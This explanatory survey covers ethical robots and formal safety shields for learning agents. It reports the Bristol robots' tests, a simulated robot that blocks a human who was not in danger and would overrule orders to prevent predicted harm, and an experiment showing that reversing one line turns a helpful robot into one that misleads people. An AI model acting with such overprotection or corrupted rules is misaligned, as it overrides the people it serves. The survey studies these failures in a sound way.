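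Vanderelst and Winfield tested the ranking in four experiments, all with the same code:

- With the human standing still and silent, the robot abandoned a dangerous destination for the safe one.
- When the human ordered it to the dangerous table, it went.
- When the human walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way, and in doing so came closer to the danger than the human did.
- When the human gave an order and then walked towards danger, the robot first stopped the human and then carried out the order.

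These results show that the scoring produces the intended ranking in four situations the experimenters designed for the test. Recognition was again easy because the robot listened for only two sentences, one for each table, and overhead cameras tracked both robots.

The layer partly remedies dithering by imposing the best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, so that small fluctuations do not make the robot switch. All four experiments had only one human, so they did not test this margin on the dilemma that the e-puck had failed to resolve. If two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would beat the other by 0.2, and the robot might continue what it was already doing.

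Vanderelst did program a Nao version of that dilemma. Winfield (2016), in *Could we make a moral machine?*, captions the video "our indecisive robot can save them both", but doesn't report how often it did. The robot may have been able to save both simply because it had more time. In the four published experiments, the rescuer walked at up to 8 centimetres a second and the "human" at only 3.

### Too much protection

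*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of the ethical layer in simulation by students at the University of Bergen in Norway. They placed a simulated robot and a simulated human on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of them covered in lava. Their robot has less information than the Nao, which chose between two known destinations. It sees only which way the human is facing and how far away the lava is. It treats the human as in low danger at six tiles and in high danger at four or fewer, and it steps in at low danger.

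In one test, Alvarez and colleagues moved the human's destination so that the path ran close to the lava but never crossed it. The robot blocked the human anyway, a false block that occurred because it has to guess where the human is going. A smaller danger distance would avoid this, but then the robot might step in too late. The robot can also miss violations, because a human who zigzags can reach the lava without ever facing it.

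Under Asimov's first law, the false block is not a mistake, since the human came to no harm. Alvarez and colleagues observe that a robot could satisfy the law by keeping its owners indoors for life. Adding the second law, which requires obedience, would not help, because if the human told the robot to get out of the way, it would still predict harm, and preventing harm outranks obeying orders.

For two humans, the students used a smaller grid and a simple tie-break. The robot goes to the human in greater danger, or to the last one on its list if the danger is equal. This settles the choice without a moral reason, and in the run they illustrate, the robot still failed to save one of the two. The students ran both scenarios many times but report no success rates, so their study identifies kinds of error but not how common they are.

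### One line between helping and harming

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) next asked how hard it would be to turn an ethical robot into a harmful one. They based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, but used two large buttons on the floor instead of cups. One Nao played the human, who did not know which button was correct. The other was her assistant, and the experimenters told it the answer.

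The assistant can do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one. It works out from the human's direction of travel which button she is approaching, and it assumes that she will go wherever it points. For each option it predicts where both of them will end up and applies the same formula as before, except that *d* is now the distance from the wrong button. This gives a score for the human, *q*<sub>human</sub>, and one for the robot, *q*<sub>robot</sub>. A single line of code then determines the value *q* of the option:

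$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{helping:}\quad & q=q_{\text{human}}\\
\text{competing:}\quad & q=q_{\text{robot}}\\
\text{harming:}\quad & q=-q_{\text{human}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The layer imposes the option with the highest value if the best and worst values differ by more than 0.2. Suppose the human is walking towards the wrong button. If the assistant does nothing, she reaches it and scores 0.08. If it points to the correct button, she is predicted to switch and score close to 1, so the helpful assistant points. With the minus sign, the same two options are worth −0.08 and about −1, so the assistant does nothing.

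The robots behaved accordingly. The helpful assistant waved the human away from the wrong button and did not intervene when she chose correctly. The competing robot went to the correct button whatever she did, and blocked her if she was heading there too. The harmful robot pointed her to the wrong button whenever she had chosen correctly. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each robot and each initial choice, which is enough for a demonstration. They concede that the result is hardly surprising, because helping and harming someone both require predicting what will happen to them.

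Create Digital mistakenly printed the e-puck rule with its condition reversed. Under the printed version, the robot looks after itself whenever its choice makes a difference to the human, so it would never rescue anybody.

The damage from a reversal depends on what the module can do. The ethical layer selects the robot's action, so reversing its score makes it select the most harmful action available. Reversing the ethical governor's verdict would let through attacks that it should stop, but the robot would still do only what its controller suggested, because the governor cannot propose an attack. Policy shaping would be as easy to reverse as the ethical layer. Changing the minus sign in its formula to a plus would add value to every action that the moral classifier flags, so a more accurate classifier would make the agent act immorally more reliably.

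Vanderelst and Winfield worry about three ways this could happen. A manufacturer could build in subtle misconduct for profit, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A user or technician could choose bad settings if the robot's ethics were adjustable. They think the most serious risk is that hackers could reverse the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Fixed settings would prevent the second problem. Encryption would make hacking harder, and so would requiring the robot to verify its rules with a secure server and switch its ethics off if the check failed. However, they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker.

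They also argue that explicit ethics makes a robot uniquely vulnerable, because so much of its behaviour depends on a few rules. Their experiment does not establish this, since they did not try to corrupt a robot without an ethical layer. Anyone who can rewrite the layer can probably rewrite the controller as well. The layer does give an attacker a ready-made prediction of what is good or bad for the human, which they would otherwise have to build. But keeping the layer separate also helps the defender, who has only a few lines to inspect. A reversed sign in those lines would show up in the first test run, though a slight bias towards the manufacturer's own products might not.

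### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield once described his robots to Create Digital as "kind of 'safety plus'", and critics have used the same phrase to deny that such robots are ethical at all. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues reply that a person who stops a child from walking into a hole performs a moral act because of the intention behind it. They accept that a robot has no intentions, but argue that it embodies the good intentions of its designers. The shell game complicates this defence because the helpful and harmful assistants differ by only one line of code, so the designers' intention is found only in that line.

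Their survey found just five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics and in controlled laboratory settings. Besides the Bristol robots, the Andersons' system and the robot mediator for patients, it lists two robots that reason about permission and obligation. One, from Selmer Bringsjord's group, guards a prisoner of war and has to decide whether to respond to an attack with violence. The other, by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, refuses instructions that would damage it.

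Winfield has changed his mind about ethical robots more than once. Until 2014 he thought they were impossible. In the preprint of their shell-game paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) advocated ethical robots and called for laws to prevent misuse of such robots, but in the published version (2018) they expressed serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into any safety-critical robot. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield confirms that he changed his mind during those two years and gives driverless cars as an example where the risk is too great.

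In the title of his 2025 talk, he says that we probably shouldn't make ethical robots. He told the audience that no ethical robots were in use in the real world and that none seemed likely for some years. He considers the conduct of the people who design and use robots a much more pressing concern. In March 2026, he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148*.

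## Mathematical proof: safety shields and verified decision rules

The 33 runs with two "humans" exposed the Bristol robot's dithering, but no number of runs could have ruled out other faults in the consequence engine. A proof can do so within the limits of its model. Some researchers use proof to verify that an existing action check follows its rule. Others have a program compute a shield, a check that is correct by construction.

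### Model checking the consequence engine

Winfield verified his own engine with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, two computer scientists at the University of Liverpool. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), they rewrote the engine in Java because their model checker runs Java programs. The checker has to follow every path the program could take, which is possible only with a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid.

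The hole is the central square, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can drive in a straight line to any square, while each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The rewritten engine simulates every move and keeps those that do the least harm to humans, and from these keeps those that do the least harm to the robot. An ordinary routine then picks the remaining move that ends nearest the goal. This is closer to the two-branch rule that Winfield's team published than to the weighted sum that ran on the e-pucks.

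Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because that is false in this grid. Sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the human, so a robot driving straight towards her would fall in first.

They therefore added two signals to the simulation, one for when a human was in danger and one for when the robot had a safe path to her. The signals did not affect the robot's behaviour, but the checker could refer to them. With their help, the team proved a conditional property for each human:

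$$\Box\big[\,(B_r\,\text{danger}\ \wedge\ B_r\,\text{path})\ \rightarrow\ \Box\,\neg B_r\,\text{fallen}\,\big]$$

Here □ means "always" and B_r means "the robot believes that". If the robot ever believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never afterwards believe that she has fallen.

A second program, which calculates probabilities, showed how weak this guarantee is. The first human never falls, but the second falls with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32). In every run in which she falls, the robot never has a safe path to her while she is in danger, so the condition is never met and the conditional property still holds.

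The robot's first move causes this. Nobody is in danger yet, so the robot drives to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human. The engine allows the move because it looks only one action ahead. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when a harmless move leads to a position where every option is bad.

The property also concerns only what the robot believes. A robot with its camera covered would satisfy it, since it would never believe anyone was in danger. In the grid, the beliefs were correct because the simulation supplied them. The proof therefore covers the decision rule and treats recognition and the layout of the world as conditions in the "if" part of the formula. Dennis and Fisher had earlier proved a similar result for a program that controls an autonomous vehicle. The program never carries out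 a plan it "knows" to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it takes the least unethical one.

The team then verified the engine without a grid, giving it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the checker went through every one. The engine selected an action that put the human in the hole only if all the other actions did too. It selected one that put the robot in the hole only if each alternative did the same or harmed the human.

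This second result is more useful to an engineer because it would hold for the same engine in any robot whose predictions take this form. It shows that the code follows the ranking of harms, but not that the ranking is right. Under this ranking, for example, a robot cannot come slightly too close to a person even to avoid its own destruction, and an outcome counts as equally bad in every context.

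### A norm in temporal logic

Model checking can reveal a fault such as the move to the far corner, but an engineer still has to repair it. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this repair by having a program compute, from the norm itself, a check that cannot violate that norm.

They write the norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", X "at the next step", F "now or at some later step", and U "until". The formula G(dose → X ¬dose) means that whenever the household robot gives a dose, it gives none at the next step.

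Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level}<100)\\
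\wedge\ &G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)\\
\wedge\ &G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed for the two steps after that. The third line is the same rule for opening. A program can translate any safety specification of this kind into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as one breaks the rule. The automaton for the tank tracks how long ago the valve last moved.

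The shield also needs an environment abstraction, a simplified model of how the world can change. In the tank's model, between 0 and 1 litre of water flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Safety does not depend on how the heater's energy use varies with the water level, so the abstraction leaves that out and the agent learns it by trial and error. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

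### From a game to a shield

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between two players. The environment player chooses any change in the water level that the abstraction allows, and the system player opens or closes the valve. The system player wins if the tank never violates the specification. A strategy that wins against the worst changes the environment player can choose also works when the water level changes in less harmful ways.

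The winning region is the set of states from which the system can keep to the specification for ever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with all the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. It deletes each state in which every action might lead outside the set. Every deletion can make further states unsafe, so the program repeats the step until it finds nothing more to delete. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write the step as:

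$$\text{CPre}(S)=\{\,x \mid \exists u:\ f(x,u)\subseteq S\,\}$$

Here *S* is the current set, and *f*(*x*, *u*) contains every state that could follow action *u* in state *x*. A state is retained if at least one action guarantees that the system stays in *S*.

Suppose the tank contains 96 litres and the valve opened one second ago. This breaks no rule, but the valve must stay open for two more seconds, during which 4 litres could flow in and none flow out. The controller could not stop the level from reaching 100 if that happened, so the program deletes this state.

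The same reasoning gives the level above which the valve may not open. Opening it at level *L* commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, at up to 2 litres a second. In the worst case nobody uses any hot water in the meantime:

$$L+3\times(2-0)<100\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L<94$$

The highest whole-litre level at which the valve may open is therefore 93, because at 94 the tank could reach exactly 100, which the specification forbids. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may drain away, so the level must be at least 4 litres when the valve closes. The valve can then open again, and the level stops falling because the inflow is at least as large as the outflow. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same two limits. Their game for the tank has 602 states, and their program computed the shield in less than a second.

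When the valve is closed and the tank holds 95 litres, a shield placed before the agent's choice offers only "close", and one placed after it replaces "open" with "close". Both shields use the same winning region, so they give the same guarantee. When several substitutes would be safe, the proof holds whichever one the shield picks. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues use the one closest to the agent's proposal, but note that choosing the best substitute is still an open problem.

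### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues first prove that the shield is correct, meaning that the shielded system never breaks the specification, whatever the agent proposes, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The system starts in a winning state, every winning state has an action that leads only to other winning states, and the shield permits only such actions. The proof does not depend on the agent, so the guarantee is the same for a well-trained agent and one that acts at random.

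They also prove minimal interference. The shield blocks an action only if the action has a nonzero probability of leading to a violation in some environment that fits both the abstraction and the events so far. Any less restrictive shield based on the same abstraction would therefore be unsafe in at least one such environment.

A minimally interfering shield can still block safe actions in the real tank. If the actual inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be harmless, yet the shield would block it. Engineers can remove these false blocks by measuring the flow and narrowing the abstraction. But if they narrow it too far, the real tank may do something the abstraction excludes, and the correctness proof no longer applies.

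The construction of the game determines what happens then. A state of the game combines a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction, and the program counts the following states as safe:

$$F^{g}=(F\times Q_M)\ \cup\ \big(Q\times(Q_M\setminus F_M)\big)$$

*Q* and *Q*<sub>M</sub> are the sets of states of the specification automaton and the abstraction. *F* and *F*<sub>M</sub> are the subsets in which the specification and the abstraction, respectively, have not failed. A combined state therefore counts as safe if the specification is intact or the abstraction has failed. Without the second condition, the environment player could make an impossible move, such as filling the tank at once, and the program would find no winning strategy. The program can merge all states with a failed abstraction into one "paradise state", from which the system always wins.

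Suppose a burst pipe pours 5 litres a second into the tank. Once the level rises faster than the abstraction allows, the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning. A shield that follows the construction literally then permits every action, including opening the valve at 99 litres, so the guarantee lapses when the tank most needs protection. Designers could instead make the shield trigger an alarm or a failsafe, because a rise that the abstraction rules out proves the abstraction wrong.

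A faulty sensor would be harder to catch. If the gauge stuck at 50 litres, every reading would fit the abstraction, and the shield would keep allowing the valve to open while the tank overflowed. The proof assumes that the shield receives true labels. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, the agent received only images of the screen, but the shield took the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's simulator. To enforce a norm about theft, a shield would need a label that no gauge or simulator supplies.

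### How much a proof adds to testing

An agent may need a shield even after it has passed many tests. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to reach a target without hitting anything and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials. A verification program then found situations in which each agent's neural network would choose an unsafe action.

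The two findings are compatible, because an agent that collides in 0.3 per cent of trials still has about a 74 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. In the shield comparison, the five agents had collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent without a shield and no collisions with one.

The shield changed between 5 and 11 per cent of the agents' actions but had to check every action, so the agents needed 31 to 40 times more computation to run. To reduce this, Corsi, Amir and colleagues combine verification with shielding. They first divide all possible inputs into regions and verify which regions the agent always acts safely in. The shield then runs only in the remaining regions. This keeps the guarantee, but every newly trained agent needs a new verification, whereas an ordinary shield works with any agent.

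### Shields that accept some risk

A worst-case game is of little use around other people or robots. In a narrow corridor, almost any movement could end in a collision if everyone else behaved as badly as possible, so a strict shield might rule out every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore requires safety only with high probability. It replaces the hostile opponent with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

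Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, set out the rule in detail. For each action *a*, the shield calculates *p*(*a*), the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes *a* and then chooses as safely as possible. It compares this with the safest action available:

$$\text{permit}(a)\iff \delta\cdot p(a)\ \le\ \min_{a'}\,p(a')$$

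The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield permits only the safest actions. At 0.5, it permits actions with up to twice the lowest available risk, so the limit is 2 per cent if the safest action carries a 1 per cent risk, and 60 per cent if it carries a 30 per cent risk. If some action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any, unless δ is 0.

A fixed limit, such as 5 per cent, would be easier to explain to the public, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action when every option is dangerous. The relative rule always permits the safest action, but it allows the most risk in the worst situations. Könighofer and colleagues suggest temporarily setting δ to 1 in critical situations.

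The calculation covers a fixed number of steps because, over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does. But just after the last step covered, the agent may reach a position where every option is dangerous, much as the robot in the five-by-five grid did after its first move.

Probabilistic shields also require more knowledge than the tank's shield does. Engineers can often set limits on a flow of water with some confidence, but to predict how often another robot or a pedestrian will turn left, they need a model of behaviour, which they may have to learn from observation. If the model is wrong, the calculated risks will be wrong too. In ongoing research, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) addresses the probabilistic guarantee, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement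 Learning* (2026) addresses learning the model.

### Computing the shield while the agent runs

Computing the whole shield in advance requires analysing every action in every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features in the world. Jansen's team needed about six hours to look 10 steps ahead on one map. Online shields analyse only the situations the agent is about to reach. While a service robot drives along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn the robot could take at the end, for every position the other robots might have reached by then.

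Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, on a map of similar size. Calculating up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Calculating 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so looking much further ahead would require long gaps between decisions. Könighofer and colleagues think this could suit factories, where a robot's task may last minutes.

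Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) add in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the method does not guarantee an upper limit on computing time. The agent may reach the junction before the computation finishes, so they recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait. Waiting is usually safe for a robot in a factory corridor, but not for a car in fast traffic.

### When the agent cannot see everything

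The shields described so far receive the system's true state, or at least every part of it that matters for safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier methods combining formal verification with reinforcement learning did not deal with hidden states. They study agents that must estimate the probability of each possible state from past observations. There are infinitely many possible estimates, so a program cannot go through them one by one as it can with the tank's 602 states.

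A check that has to be certain can permit only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. If the tablets in the drawer could belong to either the patient or her sister, the household robot may do only what is acceptable in both cases, which might only be asking whose they are. This is stricter than the ethical governor, which treats a target as identified once the robot's confidence passes a threshold. It also produces more false blocks, and the number grows with each possibility the robot cannot rule out. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) continues this research by building shields from smaller ones.

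### Specifications that change

An ordinary shield enforces one specification, so changing the specification requires a new shield. A robot in an unfamiliar building has this problem at almost every step, because each obstacle it discovers adds another place to avoid. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues developed a dynamic shield for this case. They divide the square area around the robot into cells, 400 of them in the coarsest version. Any combination of cells could contain obstacles, so computing every possible shield in advance would mean solving 2<sup>400</sup> problems. Instead, their program computes one small shield for each cell and combines the relevant ones as obstacles come into view.

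To combine two shields, the program permits only the actions that both permit, but that is not enough. Suppose a robot must leave a room with two exits, and one rule forbids the left exit while another forbids the right. Each rule allows the robot a way out, but together they allow none. The program has to delete this room from the combined winning region, and then every state that would force the robot into it. Without this step, two checks that each work correctly can trap an agent when run together, and the same could happen with moral norms coded separately.

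The robot also cannot sense obstacles beyond a certain range, so the shield treats everything outside the visible area as forbidden and ensures that the robot can always stay inside it. When the robot moves, the program tries to compute a shield for the new view. If that shield does not cover the robot's present position, the old one stays in force until a later shield covers the robot's position. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues prove that switching shields this way is safe and always leaves an action available. Their proof assumes that all obstacles stand still, so it does not cover a building with people walking around in it.

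The shield was tested on 70 simulated navigation problems. Preparing it took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the size of the cells, and updating it was up to five times faster than computing a new one. The updates still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, although the simulated robot made a decision every tenth of a second. A simulation can pause for the calculation, but a moving robot would have to drive more slowly or use a faster computer. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, which did not violate its safety specification.

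Ordinary safety shields cannot enforce an obligation such as "give the dose eventually", which an agent would violate by getting stuck. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) designed shields for such obligations. Their method requires a map of which states can follow which, and an agent that chooses its actions probabilistically. The shield raises the probability of actions that bring the agent closer to fulfilling the obligation. An operator can strengthen or weaken this effect while the agent is running, for example to send a robot to its charging station urgently when its battery is low.

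With a weak setting, the agent can earn almost as much reward as it would without the shield, as long as it can always reach any permitted state from any other. But it then fulfils the obligation less often, and "eventually" sets no deadline. For the household robot, the setting would affect how long a patient waits for her tablets, so choosing it is partly a moral decision.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with shields whose assumptions about the environment turn out to be false. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system will meet these guarantees". The shield monitors the assumptions while the agent is running. When an observation contradicts one of them, a program that learns logical rules from examples repairs the specification and computes a new shield. In tests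 on a mine-pump controller and Seaquest, when the environment changed, agents with these shields still obeyed their specifications and earned close to the highest possible reward.

The repair weakens the specification only when necessary. But the specification contains both assumptions about the world and the norm the shield is supposed to enforce, so designers have to decide which of the two a program may change without human approval. Arkin's governor required two-key permission for any change to its laws of war.

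## Controlled experiments: learning agents under shields and written norms

A proof can guarantee that a shielded agent keeps to its specification, but not that the agent still learns its task. A shield that blocks too many actions could prevent the agent from learning anything useful. Controlled experiments can test for this by comparing violations, reward and learning speed with and without a shield.

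### Four tasks with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues used four kinds of task. Besides the water tank and Seaquest, they had a robot visit coloured squares on a grid in a set order, and a simulated car drive clockwise round a block.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Effect of the shield on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 by 9 | Hit no wall; never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | Faster |
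| Grid, 15 by 9 | Hit no wall and no moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Faster; one version found the best route |
| Car | Hit no wall | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface with enough oxygen and no divers | Not reported | None |
| Water tank | Never overflow or run dry; leave the valve alone for three seconds after each change | Under 1 second | Same final policy, reached much sooner |

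The shielded agents broke none of these rules. Without a shield, the grid robots received penalties for violations, and the car was still crashing when training ended. Alshiekh and colleagues plot the reward per episode but do not count violations, so their results do not show how many the shields prevented.

The faster learning probably has more than one cause. A shield contains knowledge that an unshielded agent has to acquire by crashing, and in the grids this knowledge was an exact model of the environment. Some of the gain may also come from extra updates. After an unsafe proposal, a shielded robot revised its estimates of both the rejected action and the substitute, and if it had submitted a ranking of three actions, it could revise four estimates at once.

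A heavy penalty was not an adequate substitute for the shield. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot that lost many points for each unsafe action learned no faster and never reached the highest reward.

In Seaquest, the shield enforced both rules without changing the agent's score. But its inputs came directly from the simulator's internal state, and so did the wall distances that the car's shield used. So these experiments tested how a shield affects learning when recognition is perfect.

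### Why the shield has to stay on

In the larger grid, the only version of the robot that found the best route submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty when the shield rejected them. Training without this penalty gives an agent no reason to avoid unsafe actions. When the car steers at a wall, the shield turns it away and the car earns a reward for continuing clockwise, so training reinforces steering at the wall. A shield that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses has a similar effect, because the agent never learns what those actions would have done.

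Könighofer and colleagues measured this dependence in two-player Snake. A snake loses if it runs into itself or the other snake, or if its opponent eats all its own apples first. They rewarded one agent for cutting off its opponent, which forced it to take risks, and trained four versions of it. One had no shield. Another had a strict shield that blocked any action with more than a 1 per cent risk of a collision. The other two had "informed" shields, one with a 1 per cent limit and one with a 50 per cent limit, which also deducted 100 points for every blocked action.

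All three shielded versions earned more reward during training. Könighofer and colleagues then ran each final policy for 1,000 games with the shield off and another 1,000 with a strict shield on.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

When the shields were removed for testing, the agent trained without one did best. It failed to win 130 games, compared with 302 for the agent trained behind the strict shield. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an unshielded agent learns from a crash right after the move that caused it, while an agent with an informed shield is penalized for moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, which is a harder connection to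 learn.

The table gives only one policy for each kind of training, so chance may explain part of the difference. But Könighofer and colleagues found much the same pattern with a more cautious agent on another map, where the strict informed shield did markedly reduce collisions.

With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well and never collided. How an agent was trained therefore matters mainly if the shield fails or someone switches it off. In that case, the agent is more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

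### A written norm for Pac-Man

Moral and legal norms are harder to write down than a rule against collisions, because they have exceptions, override one another and use abstract terms. For example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a program also needs a statement that turning right counts as proceeding, and some definition of "safe".

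Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), wrote norms of this kind in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions in which a rule normally holds but gives way to a stronger rule or an exception. Their normative supervisor runs alongside a trained agent. At each step it translates the situation into logic, and a theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent chooses from the rest.

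They tested it on "vegan" Pac-Man, a game that Noothigattu and colleagues introduced in 2019. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 squares and eats food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game. After Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a time and he can eat them for 200 points each. The vegan norm forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370.

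The prover has no built-in idea of what eating a ghost involves, so further rules connect the norm to Pac-Man's five actions: north, south, east, west and stop. Suppose Pac-Man is at square (2,3) and a scared ghost is directly north of him at (2,4). The relevant rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{pacman}(2,3),\ \text{ghost}(2,4)\ \rightarrow\ \text{inNorthRange}\\
&\text{scared},\ \text{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\text{eat})\ \Rightarrow\ O(\neg\text{north})
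\end{aligned}
$$

O means "it is obligatory that". The first rule establishes that a move north could bring Pac-Man and the ghost together. The second turns the duty not to eat ghosts into a duty not to go north. Because the ghost moves too, the rules count an action as eating if the ghost is within one square of where Pac-Man would end up. They therefore also forbid stopping, since the ghost might walk into him. Pac-Man can still go south, east or west, unless a wall is in the way.

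If scared ghosts block a corridor on both sides, every action breaks the norm. To find the least bad actions, the supervisor subtracts the number of norms each action would break from the number it would obey, and keeps the actions with the highest result. In the corridor, eating either ghost gives the same result, so the agent's own policy decides.

This count is flawed as a moral measure because it weights every norm equally. A rule against killing would count no more than a rule against parking, and a programmer could double a norm's influence by splitting it in two.

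### Violations and scores

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games under each condition. Without the supervisor, an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate 1.70 per game. With the supervisor, it ate none, its average score fell from 1,503.5 to 1,211.7, and its share of wins rose from 87 to 92 per cent. The agent lost 340 points per game by not eating ghosts. A win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, so the five extra wins added back 50 points per game. These two effects explain almost the whole fall, so the norm had little other effect on the score.

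An agent that commits no violations in 100 games could still commit them in up to about 3 per cent of games. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) tested a similar supervised agent over 1,000 games, and the agent ate 43 ghosts.

The 2021 experiments can also be roughly compared with a learned restriction. Noothigattu and colleagues' agent had learned what to avoid from demonstrations, and ate 0.03 ghosts per game with an average score of 1,268.5. Neufeld and colleagues matched that rate of violations by supervising an agent that tended to avoid all ghosts, and it scored 1,193.4. But this agent ate only 0.05 ghosts per game without the supervisor, so there were few violations for the supervisor to prevent.

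In a "vegetarian" version, the norm protects only the blue ghost, and the supervised agent ate one blue ghost in 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor's violation reports to identify two ways this could happen. Pac-Man can end up in a corner, or he can reach a power pellet and the ghost at the same instant. In the second case, the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor evaluates the move, so the norm doesn't apply. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that its act is unethical.

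Neufeld and colleagues responded by adding a norm that keeps Pac-Man away from four risky places when the ghost is near. In the next 100 games he ate no blue ghosts, but he won 87 per cent of them instead of 94. Both the change from one violation to none and the fall in wins could easily be chance. The episode is better evidence for the value of readable rules, because the researchers could use the reports to find a fault and correct it without retraining the agent.

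### Learning the norm as well as obeying it

A supervisor that intervenes at the last moment cannot teach the agent to plan ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a car whose supervisor stops it at the gate to private land it may not cross, so it has to turn back when it could have taken another road from the start.

She therefore used the supervisor during training as well. Whenever the prover derives that an action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty. The agent learns one Q-value for violations and another for game points. One version of the agent ranks actions by a weighted sum of the two. Another considers only the actions with the best violation value and picks the one with the highest points value. The size of the penalty doesn't matter for the second version, because doubling every penalty doubles all the violation values and leaves their order unchanged.

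Neufeld tested agents in a 5-by-3 maze with one ghost and in a larger maze with two. The norm was now the more abstract duty to be benevolent, with extra rules stating that eating a ghost counts as eating a person and that eating a person is not benevolent. The table gives results over 1,000 games. In the larger maze, the agents trained on the norm used the weighted version.

| Agent | Small maze: games won | Small maze: ghosts eaten | Larger maze: games won | Larger maze: ghosts eaten |
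|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 851 | 90.8% | 1,669 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 43 |
| Trained on the norm | 82.0% | 142 | 91.9% | 34 |
| Both | 86.3% | 1 | 90.4% | 21 |

In the small maze, the supervisor alone eliminated violations but cut the agent's average score from 442 to 25. Training the agent on the norm preserved its score, but it still ate about one ghost every seven games. With both, the agent won most often and ate a single ghost, again at the instant Pac-Man took the power pellet.

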